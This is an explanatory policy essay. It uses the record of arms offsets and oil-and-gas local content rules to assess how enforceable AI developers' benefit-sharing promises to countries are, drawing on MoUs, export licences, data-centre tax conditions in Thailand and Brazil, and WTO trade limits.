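# What offset and local content regimes teach about enforcing AI benefit-sharing promises

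## What offsets, local content rules and AI benefit-sharing promises are

When a government buys fighter aircraft from a foreign company, or lets one drill for oil off its coast, it often asks for extra benefits, such as a new factory, training for engineers, orders for local firms or shared technology. In the arms trade these benefits are called offsets. In oil and gas, governments usually seek them through local content rules, which require that a set share of a project's value, labour or services come from the host country. AI companies and their home governments now promise other countries related benefits, such as use of their models, computing power, training, investment or a share of the profits.

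Offsets and local content rules are old enough to have a record of what happened after deals were signed, while AI benefit-sharing promises are mostly too recent. The older record helps show what a country ends up with when an outsider promises it benefits of this sort. One possible result is capability transfer, meaning that local firms or institutions become able to do something without the foreign company that they could not do before. Another is paper compliance, where officials record the obligation as met although little or no additional benefit arrived. A third is rent-seeking, in which people draw an income from controlling permits, partnerships or quotas and produce nothing of value for it. A single deal can lead to all three.

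### Offsets

The US Department of Commerce, which collects reports on offsets from American arms exporters, has the most developed official vocabulary for them. Its regulations define offsets as compensation practices that a buyer requires as a condition of purchase, so the supplier owes the benefit. *Reporting for Calendar Year 2025 on Offsets Agreements* (2026), a notice from the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which handles these reports, gives the example of a company that sells a fleet of military aircraft to a foreign government and agrees to train plant managers in that country. According to the notice, this arrangement distorts the true price of the aircraft.

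Offsets are either direct or indirect. A direct offset involves work or technology tied to the product bought, and an indirect offset involves something unrelated to it. *Defense Industry Offsets* (Hobbs, 2025), a doctoral dissertation on American policy, gives a direct example in which a tank maker builds a factory in the buying country to assemble the tanks. Its indirect examples include a shrimp farm as part of a radar deal, hospital repairs, tourism promotion and the marketing of surplus frozen chicken.

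Governments define direct offsets differently, so the "direct" shares in their statistics need checking before they are compared. India, Malaysia, Oman and South Africa count some defence work as direct even when it is unrelated to the weapon they are buying, while Turkey uses the word "offset" only for unrelated projects. Other governments avoid the word. Finland calls the practice industrial participation and South Korea calls it industrial cooperation. Goodman (2024), in *Blissfully Blind*, a report for the anti-corruption organisation Transparency International, attributes such relabelling to the term's poor associations.

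Hobbs counts around 80 countries with offset legislation and as many as 50 more that expect offsets without a written rule. Offsets survive mainly in defence because the World Trade Organization and the European Union treat them as a barrier to trade but allow exceptions for national security. Since 1992, American policy has been that offsets are "economically inefficient and trade distorting", and federal agencies may not encourage them unless the president makes an exception. American arms companies have told the US Department of Commerce that they usually cannot make a foreign sale without offsets.

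### One arms purchase, from tender to discharge

Suppose a defence ministry wants twenty transport aircraft and expects to pay $1 billion (the figures in this example are invented). Its rules require offsets on every foreign arms contract above a certain value. Real thresholds vary widely. Hobbs cites past figures of $1 million in Brazil and $305 million in India. The ministry issues a tender requiring the winner to provide offsets worth 50 percent of the contract. Each bidder submits an offset proposal with its price and technical offer, and the ministry weighs all three together.

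Once the ministry picks a winner, the two sides sign an offset contract alongside the purchase contract. The offset contract sets the size of the obligation (here $500 million), the deadline, the kinds of project that qualify and, usually, penalties for falling short. The 50 percent obligation here is ordinary. According to Hobbs, obligations typically run from 30 to 100 percent of the purchase price and sometimes exceed 200 percent.

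The supplier then orders wing panels from a local factory, trains local engineers to overhaul the engines, and buys furniture from local workshops to sell abroad. It files a claim for each project with the government's offset office, which decides how much offset credit to grant. Offset credit is the government's measure of how much of its obligation a supplier has met. The credit can exceed the money spent, because many governments apply a multiplier, a factor that raises the credit for activities they especially want. Here the office wants trained engineers, so it applies a multiplier of four to the training.

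| Project | Type | Money spent | Multiplier | Offset credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wing panels from a local factory | Direct | $200 million | 1 | $200 million |
| Training in engine overhaul | Direct | $50 million | 4 | $200 million |
| Furniture for export | Indirect | $100 million | 1 | $100 million |
| Total | | $350 million | | $500 million |

The credits have reached $500 million, so the office releases the supplier from its obligation. If the supplier had earned more than that, some countries would have let it bank the extra credits for a future contract or sell them to another company.

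At this point the government's file lists the activities and a value for each. It does not show whether the factory can win an order from another aircraft maker once the twenty aircraft are finished, or whether the engineers can overhaul an engine without a foreign supervisor. An official would have to check some years later to find out, when the supplier no longer has a duty to help.

### The American figures

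Public data on offsets are scarce. The best long series comes from the United States, where Congress has required an annual report since 1984. Exporters must report every offset agreement worth more than $5 million and every completed transaction for which they have claimed at least $250,000 in credit.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Offsets in Defense Trade* (2016) covers 1993 to 2015. In that period, 55 American firms signed 1,050 arms contracts that included offset agreements with 50 countries and a few multinational programmes. The contracts were worth $180.7 billion, and the firms promised offsets worth $110.9 billion, about 61 percent of the contract value. That share varied widely, from 34 percent in 1993 to 125 percent in 2003. In 2015, firms signed 38 offset agreements worth $3.1 billion with 15 countries, and the share was 38.89 percent, the second lowest of the period.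 Individual agreements that year ranged from 9.9 to 100 percent of the contract value, and nearly 95 percent of them included penalties for non-performance.

Between 1993 and 2015, suppliers spent 58.6 percent of their offset money on indirect offsets and 39.5 percent on direct offsets; firms left the small remainder unclassified. In 2015 the shares were 52.44 percent indirect and 41.84 percent direct. The largest category over the whole period was purchases from the country concerned, with 39 percent of the money, ahead of subcontracting and technology transfer. These purchases can help exporters there, but they do not obviously teach anyone new skills.

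Suppliers spent $75.6 billion on offset transactions over those years and received $88.8 billion in credit. These totals show the size of the trade but are a poor guide to default. Subtracting the credit from the $110.9 billion of agreements would not give the value of unkept promises, because agreements signed near the end of the period still had years to run and some of the early transactions fulfilled agreements that firms had signed before 1993.

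The US Commerce Department reported $1.41 billion in new offset agreements for 2021. The offset transactions that firms completed that year were 33 percent direct and 67 percent indirect. Goodman thinks the $1.41 billion figure is far too low. He took the arms sales that the US government approved through its Foreign Military Sales programme in fiscal year 2021, multiplied each by the offset percentage that the buying country demands, and got a total of $26.1 billion to $34.5 billion, roughly 18 to 24 times the official figure. Commerce attributed its low number partly to the pandemic, but Goodman concludes that the department is not receiving all the agreements that companies must report.

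The two figures measure slightly different things. Commerce counts agreements that companies signed, whereas Goodman starts from proposed sales, which can shrink, be delayed for years or fall through before there is a contract. This must explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it, because his estimate leaves out American companies' direct sales to foreign buyers, which also carry offsets. He also cites a forecast by the consulting firm Avascent of $371 billion in new offset obligations worldwide between 2021 and 2025.

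Nobody outside government can settle the disagreement, because the data on individual companies are secret. By law the Bureau of Industry and Security may publish a firm's information only if the firm authorises it, so the public sees national totals. A citizen of a buying country cannot use these to match a particular promise to a particular delivery. Congress designed the reports to measure how offsets affect American industry. Their "technology transfer" entries record what a supplier spent and what credit it received, but the reports contain no data on whether anyone learned to use the technology.

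### Local content rules

Local content rules involve a similar bargain but calculate it differently. *A Local Content Decision Tree for Emerging Producers* (Marcel, Tissot and colleagues, 2016), a paper from the London policy institute Chatham House, describes the aim in oil and gas as keeping more of the resource's value in the domestic economy and linking the oil sector to the rest of that economy. It cites estimates that 82 to 90 percent of the world's reserves are in countries with legal provisions on local content.

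In another invented case, a government grants a foreign company a licence to develop an offshore field, on condition that 40 percent of its spending on goods and services goes to local suppliers. If the company spends $1 billion in a year, $400 million must go to those suppliers. The company submits a plan, hires contractors, and reports its spending to the petroleum regulator, which checks the percentage and may penalise a shortfall. How much spending counts depends heavily on the definition of a local supplier. Purchases from a firm with a local address that imports steel pipe and resells it at a markup might count in full under one definition and hardly at all under another. Marcel and colleagues list loose definitions among the common faults of such policies.

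An offset is a fixed sum that the supplier can work off, whereas a local content percentage applies for as long as the licence says, which may be the life of the field. The work it covers also changes over that time. Construction employs thousands of people for a short time, while production employs hundreds, often with more advanced skills, for 15 to 30 years. A company can therefore report high local employment during construction while foreigners hold the jobs that require experience and sophisticated training, a pattern that Marcel and colleagues say is widespread.

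They sort the possible gains by where they arise in the economy. Backward linkages run from the oil company to its supply chain, through local purchases, jobs and know-how. Forward linkages are plants that process the oil, such as refineries. Lateral linkages are skills, services and infrastructure that the oil industry pays for and other industries can use, such as a welding school whose graduates also find work in shipyards. Lateral linkages matter most for a country with a small field, because the oil work will end and its workers will need jobs in other industries.

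### AI benefit sharing

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, uses "benefit sharing" for any effort that helps people in other countries gain from AI, economically or in wider social ways, and do so sooner. It distinguishes three forms.

- **Resources:** the ingredients for building AI, such as data, computing power, skilled people and information about how developers train their models.
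- **Access:** use of finished AI systems, through ordinary applications, through programming interfaces that let local developers build on a model, or through open-source models that anyone can run.
- **Proceeds:** money, for example a portion of AI companies' profits or of the tax revenue from them, paid out as cash transfers, as shares in the companies or through a global development fund.

The definition of benefit sharing covers more than promises and could include a tax treaty or a charitable grant. An AI benefit-sharing promise is a commitment by an AI developer or its home government to give others AI resources, access to AI systems or a share of the proceeds. A promise to let others use models on stated terms is an access commitment.

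Dennis and colleagues also find three motives behind the calls for sharing. The first is inclusive economic growth, which means getting AI's gains to low- and middle-income countries sooner than the market would. The second is technological self-determination. Most countries depend on systems they did not help develop, and some want the means to shape the technology themselves. The third is geopolitical, since a country that leads in AI may share to win partners, draw others into common safety rules, or keep a rival out of a market. A United Nations body may see an offer as development aid while officials in Washington see the same offer as a tool of competition.

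The form of benefit-sharing that satisfies each party depends on its motive. For a ministry that wants cheaper tutoring in its schools, access to an AI model may be enough. A ministry that wants its own researchers to train models needs computing power and skilled people, which access to somebody else's chatbot will not supply. A share of the proceeds lets the recipient choose what to spend it on. A government that shares for geopolitical reasons also has an interest in being able to stop, and Dennis and colleagues warn that powerful actors could use shared benefits to press weaker ones into policies they would otherwise refuse. A change in foreign policy can end a ministry's access to a model more easily than it can take away the engineers the ministry has trained.

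### Additionality and absorptive capacity

The first thing to ask about any of these promises is how much of the benefit would not have come without the promise. This part is called additionality. Suppose a father pays his daughter five dollars for every book she reads, and she keeps reading two a month, as she did before. She has met the terms, but the payments have added no reading.

Goodman writes that offsets "would not exist without an arms sale". That is true of the offset contract, but the work it covers might have happened anyway. If the aircraft maker in the example above had already been buying wing panels from the same factory for ten years, the $200 million of credit rewarded it for carrying on. Dennis and colleagues raise the same problem for AI, which they call redundancy. They observe that ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama were already available in most countries, so a promise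 only to make AI available might add little. They reply that sharing could still make the benefits spread faster and reach more places. That is fair, but additionality then depends on dates and prices, which a promise has to state before anyone can test whether it adds anything.

A country also needs the skills, firms and budgets to use what it receives, which together make up its absorptive capacity. Marcel and colleagues give the example of a government that counts its welders and reports that it has enough, without finding out which kind of welding the oil project requires. They also warn against the opposite error of training highly specialised petroleum engineers in a country with a small petroleum field and little basic education, since the few who qualify may leave.

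People need computers and reliable internet access before an AI model is useful to them, and Dennis and colleagues expect countries short of both to gain less. They consider funding for basic digital infrastructure one of the forms of sharing that are promising and low-risk enough to begin immediately.

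## How promises are obtained

Foreign suppliers rarely promise a factory or a training school unless the government controls something they want and can withhold it until they agree. Usually this is a large purchase, a licence to extract a resource, entry to a market or relief from tax. The size of the promise depends on what the supplier would lose by walking away. Whether the supplier keeps it depends partly on what the government still controls after the deal is signed.

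### Where bargaining power comes from

The offsets a buyer can obtain are limited by how much the supplier gains from the sale. In a hypothetical case, an aircraft maker expects to earn $150 million from a sale and could earn $50 million by building the same aircraft for another customer. The sale is worth $100 million more than the alternative, so the company will accept offsets that cost it up to $100 million, and more only if it can raise the price to cover the difference. This limit applies to the supplier's cost, which can be far below the credit the government records. The buyer can get closer to the limit when two manufacturers want the order, because each has to outbid the other, whereas a sole bidder can offer very little.

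A ministry buying arms has the most bargaining power between issuing the tender and choosing a winner. Once it announces its choice, the losing bidders send their teams home, and the ministry has to negotiate any later change to the offset contract with one company.

Oil and minerals cannot move, so a company that wants a particular field has to deal with the government that owns it. But before drilling, nobody knows how much is there, and the company can explore in other countries instead. A government with proven reserves can therefore ask for much more local content than one offering untested seabed.

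In 2024, Indonesia used access to its market to press Apple for investment, barring it from selling the iPhone 16. Indonesia requires smartphones to have 40 percent local content, and manufacturers can meet part of that requirement by investing in local innovation. Apple had invested about $95 million of the roughly $109 million it had promised. The government lifted the ban in early 2025 after Apple agreed to invest more, including in a plant to make AirTag tracking devices. Indonesia has about 280 million people. If a country of three million passed the same rule, Apple might stop selling phones there.

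A government offering a tax break starts in a weaker position than an arms buyer. A data-centre company can usually choose among several countries and will compare their offers, and the government gives up its own revenue to get the promise. The government does have one advantage over an arms buyer, because companies claim tax relief over several years and officials can ask for proof that a promise has been kept before granting the relief.

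AI developers want electricity, land, capital, components and customers. Countries differ greatly in how much of these they can supply, and a country that can offer only its ministries as customers has less to bargain with. Abu Dhabi can offer capital, and *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) reports that funds in the region were discussing a part in an OpenAI financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion. South Korea can offer memory chips. When OpenAI signed a memorandum with the Korean science ministry about possible data centres, it also announced, in *Samsung and SK join Stargate*, that Samsung Electronics and SK hynix planned to raise production towards 900,000 wafer starts a month (a wafer is the silicon disc that a manufacturer cuts into chips).

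### Why the balance shifts after signature

Raymond Vernon, an economist at Harvard Business School, described the "obsolescing bargain" in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971). Before a mine exists, the foreign company has the money and expertise and can go elsewhere, so the government offers generous terms to attract it. Once the company has dug the mine, it cannot move it, the risk of failure has passed, and local officials have learned how the business works. The original terms now look too generous, and the government raises taxes, demands more local hiring or takes over the mine.

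Chile's copper industry followed this path. Two American companies, Anaconda and Kennecott, owned its largest mines. The Chilean government raised their taxes and, in the late 1960s, bought majority stakes in the mines. In 1971 congress voted unanimously to nationalise what remained in foreign hands.

Bargaining power shifts away from the side with more sunk costs, meaning money or effort it has spent and cannot recover. This helps explain why governments can tighten local content rules on oilfields that are already producing. Vernon's idea fails when a company must still decide on the next round of investment, or keeps improving a technology the host needs, because that company still has bargaining power. Stephen Kobrin (1987), in *Testing the Bargaining Hypothesis in the Manufacturing Sector in Developing Countries*, found that manufacturers with changing technology kept their position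 far better than mining companies did.

An arms buyer loses bargaining power over time, the reverse of Vernon's case. It pays in instalments while the supplier builds the aircraft, so by the last delivery the supplier has most of the money. The buyer's fleet will then need spare parts, software updates and compatible weapons from the same company for perhaps thirty years. Offset deadlines often fall late in this period, when the buyer most needs the supplier's goodwill. A defence ministry such as India's, whose suppliers have left many offset commitments unfulfilled, must weigh each penalty against the risk of trouble with the next shipment of parts.

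A ministry that comes to depend on a hosted AI service has even less leverage, because the service runs on the developer's computers and there is no plant in the country to seize. The developer can raise its price, retire the version of the model that the ministry uses, forbid some uses or end the service, and its home government may be able to order it to do so. By then the ministry has trained its staff, rewritten its procedures and built software around the model.

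A government can switch AI models much more easily than fighter aircraft, because several companies sell comparable models and it can run open-source ones itself. But a ministry can switch only if it owns its data and has written its software to work with more than one model. Both are cheap to arrange at the start of a project and expensive later.

Data centres fall between these cases. The building and the power connection cannot be moved, but the chips lose much of their value within a few years and the models stay under the developer's control. Chavez (2025), in *U.S. AI Statecraft*, a study for Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, calls the Gulf arrangement a hybrid form of sovereignty, in which Gulf governments pay for and host the infrastructure while American firms often control the cloud software, the supply of advanced chips and the models. At Stargate UAE, a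 planned ten-square-mile campus in Abu Dhabi, the Emirati company G42 provides the capital and owns the site, and OpenAI and other American companies are to run the AI systems. Because the host has sunk the money, Vernon's argument implies that the foreign side will gain bargaining power as the campus is built.

### What AI developers have promised countries

Most AI developers have made their promises to countries in documents that are not legally binding. The most common is the memorandum of understanding (MoU), a signed statement of intentions. The table lists the main deals in rough order of legal force.

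| Deal | Form | What it fixes | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, February 2026 | Voluntary pledge | Work on usage data and on testing in more languages | Nobody |
| Microsoft in India, December 2025 | Company announcement | $17.5 billion of investment from 2026 to 2029 | Nobody, from the announcement alone |
| OpenAI and the UK, July 2025 | MoU | Subjects to explore | Nobody |
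| OpenAI and South Korea, October 2025 | MoU | A study of data-centre opportunities | Probably nobody |
| Google DeepMind and the UK, December 2025 | MoU | An automated laboratory in 2026 | Probably nobody |
| Anthropic and Rwanda, February 2026 | MoU | A term of three years | Probably nobody |
| OpenAI and Singapore, May 2026 | MoU | More than S$300 million from OpenAI | Probably nobody, without a further contract |
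| OpenAI and Chile, November 2026 | MoU | Nothing yet | Nobody |
| OpenAI and Argentina, October 2025 | Letter of intent | Purchase of computing capacity after construction | Probably nobody, until there is a purchase contract |
| OpenAI and Malta, May 2026 | Agreement with the government | Free ChatGPT Plus for citizens | Malta, if it has a contract for the subscriptions |
| OpenAI and Abu Dhabi, November 2026 | Four signed agreements | Five years, for one of the four | The signatories, on unpublished terms |
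| Microsoft and G42, April 2024 | Binding assurance agreement | Security and export-control duties | The two companies, with penalties and arbitration |

The New Delhi commitments came out of the AI summit that India hosted in February 2026. Foreign developers and Indian AI companies committed to publishing anonymised, aggregated data on how people use AI, so that governments can judge its effects on jobs and skills, and to improving the testing of models in more languages and cultural settings. Neither commitment gives any country access, money or training, but the usage data would help a government see whether a separate deal with a developer had changed anything, if it were broken down by country.

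OpenAI has made more country deals than its rivals, through its OpenAI for Countries programme. OpenAI (2025) launched the programme on 7 May 2025, saying that many governments wanted help to build data centres like its Stargate project in the United States. According to New Energy Events' *OpenAI signs letter of intent for data center in Patagonia*, the energy company Sur Energy leads the $25 billion Stargate project in Argentina, while OpenAI pays nothing upfront and becomes the main buyer of computing capacity once the data centre is built. This leaves the construction risk with Sur Energy and its backers. Argentina contributes tax and regulatory benefits under its incentive scheme for large investments.

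OpenAI's deal with Chile is the clearest example of how little an MoU can contain. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI for Chile aims to train civil servants and back startups*, reports that the science minister, Ximena Lincolao, signed it on the sidelines of a conference in California. The two sides will explore using AI for the science ministry's paperwork and train civil servants to use it safely, and startups may get technical advice and mentoring. A joint team will set goals and write a first work plan, and what each side provides will be decided later. OpenAI wrote in its announcement, "The MoU sets no investment or purchasing commitment."

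Chile is as free to walk away as OpenAI is, and an MoU of this kind lets a ministry that does not yet know what it needs try things out without a tender. An early contract might commit it to a product that is obsolete within a year. But *Ministra Lincolao acuerda con OpenAI capacitar funcionarios y abre puerta a servicios* (2026), an article on the Chilean news site El Mostrador, reports that the first stage is free and that public bodies will pay if they decide to develop specific projects. By the time they negotiate a price, their staff will have trained with OpenAI's help and their plans may assume its products. Chile would be in a better position if it secured the prices for the paid stage, or the right to bring in other suppliers, before the free stage started.

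The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* is also, by its own terms, "voluntary, not legally binding", and OpenAI described its contents as "non-binding commitments to explore". Under the memorandum, OpenAI may share technical information on the capabilities and risks of models through the UK's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. Britain already had staff who could use such information, but the same clause would be worth much less to a country without a comparable institute.

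Google DeepMind's memorandum with Britain is more specific. The company promised an automated laboratory for materials research in 2026 and priority access to some of its scientific AI tools for British researchers. Anyone can check whether the laboratory has opened, but "priority access" is harder to check because it depends on when researchers in other countries get the same tools.

Singapore also obtained a commitment of more than S$300 million from OpenAI, according to *OpenAI launches Applied AI Lab in Singapore*, a press release from the country's digital ministry, MDDI. The memorandum has three pillars, with an applied AI laboratory at the centre. A sum is easier to monitor than an intention to explore, but this one measures only OpenAI's spending. Much of it could go on salaries for OpenAI's own engineers in Singapore, and the country would gain lasting skills only if those engineers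 were local or trained others.

Anthropic's agreement with Rwanda covers health, education and public administration. It includes access to Claude models, credits to pay for their use, and training for public-sector developers and teachers. Microsoft's $17.5 billion promise to India is much larger and came with a goal of giving 20 million Indians AI skills by 2030. India is a very large market for cloud computing, so Microsoft might have spent much of the money without any understanding with the government, and the announcement does not separate out that part.

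Constantin reports that Malta agreed in May 2026 to give its citizens free ChatGPT Plus, the paid version of OpenAI's chatbot. This is the simplest kind of access commitment, and people can use it from the day it starts. If Malta has bought the subscriptions, it has a customer's rights only until they expire. The government would then have to pay again or explain to voters why the service had stopped, which gives OpenAI a strong position at renewal.

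The Abu Dhabi agreements are closer to ordinary business contracts. Gulf News' *Sheikh Khaled meets Sam Altman, witnesses signing of agreements with OpenAI* (2026) carries the state news agency's account of all four. The state oil company ADNOC will use OpenAI's models across its operations. Mubadala, a sovereign investment fund, will use them to find opportunities and assess risks. The emirate's government is translating a set of its regulations into a form AI systems can read, so that the systems can help officials check permit and certificate applications. Inception42, a subsidiary of G42, will work with OpenAI for five years to bring its models to government, businesses and schools.

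Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments*, notes that the regulations project already has a pilot in production on food imports, running on chips inside the UAE. Officials make the final decisions and can trace each assessment back to the rule behind it. Local computing protects the emirate's data from some outside interference but does not give the emirate control of the model. The machine-readable regulations may be the more durable gain, provided that Abu Dhabi owns them and can use them with another company's model.

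The state news agency's account includes no prices or penalties, so an outsider cannot tell what happens if either side fails to meet its obligations. The parties presumably know, since companies do not normally sign a five-year commercial agreement without termination terms. Private contracts are easier to enforce than memoranda but harder for citizens to monitor.

Microsoft's partnership with G42 has the strongest enforcement terms on the public record. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024 and took a seat on its board. The two companies also signed an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, which the American and Emirati governments had input into but are not parties to. The companies have not released the text, so Chavez describes its terms from public reporting. Both companies must comply with American export controls, meet higher security standards and prevent the diversion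 of technology to others. A joint committee is meant to review compliance every quarter. For breaches, the agreement provides for financial penalties and arbitration in London, which gives Microsoft a remedy outside the Emirati courts.

These duties protect American technology, and they fall most heavily on G42. When the partnership began, the companies also said they would support a $1 billion fund for developers, the kind of benefit other countries hope for, but the penalties Chavez describes apply to the security terms. So in the most enforceable AI country deal on record, the binding terms are mainly the recipient's obligations, even though suppliers and their governments can write binding terms when they want to.

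### The American government's part

OpenAI says its Chilean deal has the support of the US Commerce Department's American SI Exports Program, of which it is an "anchor partner" ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the administration's official term for AI). The programme goes back to an executive order President Trump signed in July 2025. Groups of companies propose complete export packages of chips, data-centre equipment, models, security and applications. The government can help the packages it selects with loans, loan guarantees, political risk insurance and diplomatic support.

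For a recipient, this can bring cheaper finance and a more reliable supplier. It also means that one party to the deal measures success by American exports, so it has good reason to help Chile buy AI services and little reason to help it manage without them.

Washington's greater power comes from export licences. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which collects the American reports on offsets, also decides which advanced chips may leave the country. Under a preliminary agreement with the UAE that Chavez describes, the United States would allow exports of up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, about 100,000 to G42 and the other 400,000 to American companies operating in the UAE. Chavez expected the licences to ban Chinese technology and personnel and to require activity logs, audits and American rights of inspection. As of October 2025, Stargate UAE had no assurance agreement like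 the one between Microsoft and G42, and the two governments were still negotiating its security terms. The following month, the Commerce Department approved the sale of the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each to G42 and HUMAIN, a Saudi state-owned AI company.

Yearly deliveries preserve the leverage that an arms buyer loses once it has paid. If the UAE breaks a condition, the United States can refuse the next shipment of chips instead of suing, and the UAE needs that shipment because chips become outdated quickly. Few recipient governments have built similar leverage for themselves into their deals. They could do so by paying a developer each year only after it delivers that year's training, or by releasing land and power for a data centre in stages.

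The UAE also made promises to the United States. In May 2025 the two governments announced that the UAE would build, finance or invest in American data centres at least as large and powerful as those in the Emirates. In effect, the buyer promised an offset to the seller. The American government has held since 1992 that offsets distort trade, but it was willing to obtain a similar benefit when it controlled the scarce good.

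### Conditions on data-centre tax breaks

Governments that cannot restrict the supply of chips can still put conditions on tax relief. Thailand and Brazil both did so in 2026, and their rules are more precise than almost anything in the country deals.

Thailand's Board of Investment, which grants tax incentives, issued rules on 6 February 2026 that require a data-centre company to submit and carry out two plans before it can benefit from an exemption from corporate income tax. *Thailand Ties Data Center Tax Breaks to Workforce and Supply Chain Development* (2026), a summary by the law firm Tilleke & Gibbins, describes both plans. The workforce plan covers training for students and technicians, joint courses with Thai universities, research with Thai partners, and help for small Thai firms in electrical systems and IT. The supply-chain plan must include passing on knowledge of design, construction,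 cooling, security, and power and water management, and either using equipment made in Thailand or giving work to specialist Thai firms.

The training and joint courses must reach at least ten times as many people as the project employs, and must continue for as long as the exemption lasts. A company that falls below this threshold must also run research or skills programmes for small firms throughout the period. Data centres employ few people for their cost, so this threshold is low for them. A site with 50 staff might cost a billion dollars but would need only 500 participants, or about 63 a year over an eight-year exemption. A rule that scaled training with the value of the exemption would require more from the projects that receive the most public money.

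Thailand checks the plans twice. Before a company uses the exemption, it must show binding commitments, such as signed agreements with colleges. The state has the most power at this point because it has not yet given anything up. When the project reaches full operation, officials compare the plans with the original application, the company's accounts and letters from its partners. The training has to continue for years after this second check, but Tilleke & Gibbins mention no later one.

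Brazil's conditions took longer to arrive. The government created a special tax regime for data centres, called Redata, by provisional measure in September 2025. Such a measure takes effect at once but lapses unless Congress approves it in time, and Redata lapsed in February 2026. Dialogue Earth's *‘AI for whom?’* attributes the delay partly to the gas industry, which wanted projects that use natural gas to qualify. The government's allies reintroduced the regime as an ordinary bill, now Law 15.504, which the Senate passed on 1 September. *Data center incentives become law, but disputes around them remain* (Ribeiro, 2026) reports that President Lula signed it on 15 September, after a year and a half of false starts.

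Brazil's law suspends several federal taxes on data-centre equipment for five years. The government estimates that this will cost 5.2 billion reais in 2026 (about $1 billion) and roughly 1 billion reais in each of the next two years, according to *Sancionada lei de incentivo para a instalação de data centers* (2026), from the Senate's news service, Senado Notícias. In return, companies must use renewable or low-emission electricity and reserve a share of their computing capacity for the Brazilian market. Rojas (2026), in *Brazil's Senate Clears Data Centre Tax Breaks*, puts that share at 10 percent. Companies must also invest 2 percent of the value of the equipment covered by the tax relief in research, development and innovation, with part of the money going to the North, Northeast and Centre-West regions.

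A company that imports $1 billion of servers under Redata has a research obligation of $20 million. Two of the suspended taxes, the import versions of the PIS and Cofins social contributions, had a combined rate of 11.75 percent for 2026, according to the accounting firm BDO. On $1 billion they come to about $117 million, nearly six times the research money. The comparison is not exact, because companies can often reclaim part of these contributions later and the law suspends other taxes too. Still, it suggests that the research condition returns only a small part of what the state gives up, so the case for Redata has to rest mainly on the data centres themselves.

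The 10 percent domestic quota is meant to stop foreign companies from using Brazilian electricity to serve only foreign customers. Brazil's finance minister told reporters that only 40 percent of Brazilian data was processed in the country, so there is domestic demand to serve. But the quota may not change much, because a foreign social network that builds in Brazil to serve its Brazilian users might meet it without altering its plans.

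Much depends on rules the government had not yet written when the law passed. Queiroz (2026), in *Senado aprova Redata sem mudanças de mérito e projeto vai à sanção*, points to two late changes of wording. Tax relief on imports now depends on whether Brazil has "equivalent national production", and officials may consider price, quantity, delivery times and technology in deciding this. The energy condition now allows low-emission sources as well as renewable ones, but does not list them. Because the law does not name gas, the gas industry can take its case to the officials who draft the definition. Neither companies considering an investment in Brazil nor the country's negotiators can yet know exactly what the law will require. The law does provide for sanctions if companies fail to comply, which makes it much stronger than a memorandum.

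### Limits in trade law

International law forbids many of the demands governments would like to make. The main restriction on local content is the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Trade-Related Investment Measures, known as TRIMs. It prohibits rules that make a company buy or use domestic products, whether they set a quantity, a value or a share of production. It covers both compulsory rules and conditions a company must meet "to obtain an advantage". A tax break that depends on buying local servers is therefore as unlawful as a direct order to buy them. The WTO's agreement on subsidies contains a similar ban.

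TRIMs applies only to trade in goods, so a government can ask for training, university courses or research spending without breaching it. This may be one reason the Thai and Brazilian conditions rely so heavily on these. Thailand's supply-chain plan comes closest to a breach, since one way to satisfy it is to install equipment made in Thailand. The alternative of hiring Thai specialists makes the rule easier to defend, because a company can qualify without buying local goods.

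Brazil lost a WTO case of this kind, which the European Union and Japan brought against several of its tax programmes. One programme cut taxes for makers of computer and telecommunications equipment who carried out production steps in Brazil. A panel ruled against Brazil in 2017, and the Appellate Body upheld most of the main findings in 2018. Redata's test of equivalent national production could raise the same issue. If officials apply the test only to import duty, they are using the ordinary freedom to set tariffs within agreed limits. If they also use it to deny relief from internal taxes, they would favour domestic goods in the way the WTO ruled against.

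Enforcement of these WTO rules has weakened. The Appellate Body has had too few members to hear cases since December 2019, because the United States blocked new appointments. A government that loses before a panel can now keep the ruling from taking effect by appealing it. Indonesia did this in 2022 after a panel ruled against its ban on nickel ore exports and its requirement that companies process the ore domestically.

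Offsets in public purchasing fall under a separate treaty, the WTO's Agreement on Government Procurement, under which a government may not "seek, take account of, impose or enforce" any offset in covered purchases. The definition of an offset includes local content, technology licensing and investment, so the ban covers most of what a country might want from an AI developer. The treaty binds only the WTO members that chose to join. The EU, Britain, Singapore, South Korea and the United States have joined, but Brazil, Chile, India, Indonesia, Thailand and the UAE have not. The treaty exempts arms and other purchases that a government considers indispensable to national security, and developing countries can, when they join, negotiate temporary permission to use offsets.

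This treaty probably helps to explain why some AI country deals are so vague. If it covered the purchase, a British official who bought ChatGPT licences on condition that OpenAI open a laboratory in London could breach it. Signing a non-binding memorandum about laboratories and buying software through a separate tender avoids the problem. The British memorandum says that it does not prejudice future procurement decisions. This separation keeps purchasing fair to rival suppliers, but it also stops the government from making the purchase depend on the benefit, which is the strongest leverage it has. Chile and Thailand are outside the treaty, so they can set such conditions unless another trade agreement forbids it.

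European defence ministries face a stricter version of the same rule. EU treaties ban discrimination between suppliers from different member states, and a 2009 directive requires open competition for most military purchases. Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets a ministry depart from these rules to protect "essential security interests". In its guidance, the European Commission accepts that this may occasionally justify an offset connected with defence production, but it rejects indirect civilian offsets because they do not protect security. The EU does have a content rule of its own. Under SAFE, a 2025 scheme that lends member states up to €150 billion for weapons, components from outside the EU and a few partner countries can make up no more than 35 percent of a product's component costs.

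Recent American trade deals go further than the WTO rules because they bind one country in favour of another's companies. In July 2025, Indonesia agreed to a framework that lowered a threatened American tariff from 32 to 19 percent. In exchange it agreed, among other things, to exempt American companies and goods from its local content requirements, the kind of rule that had brought Apple back to negotiations a few months earlier. In October 2025, Malaysia agreed not to make American cloud and social media companies pay into a domestic fund. Such payments would have been a modest way to claim a share of their proceeds.

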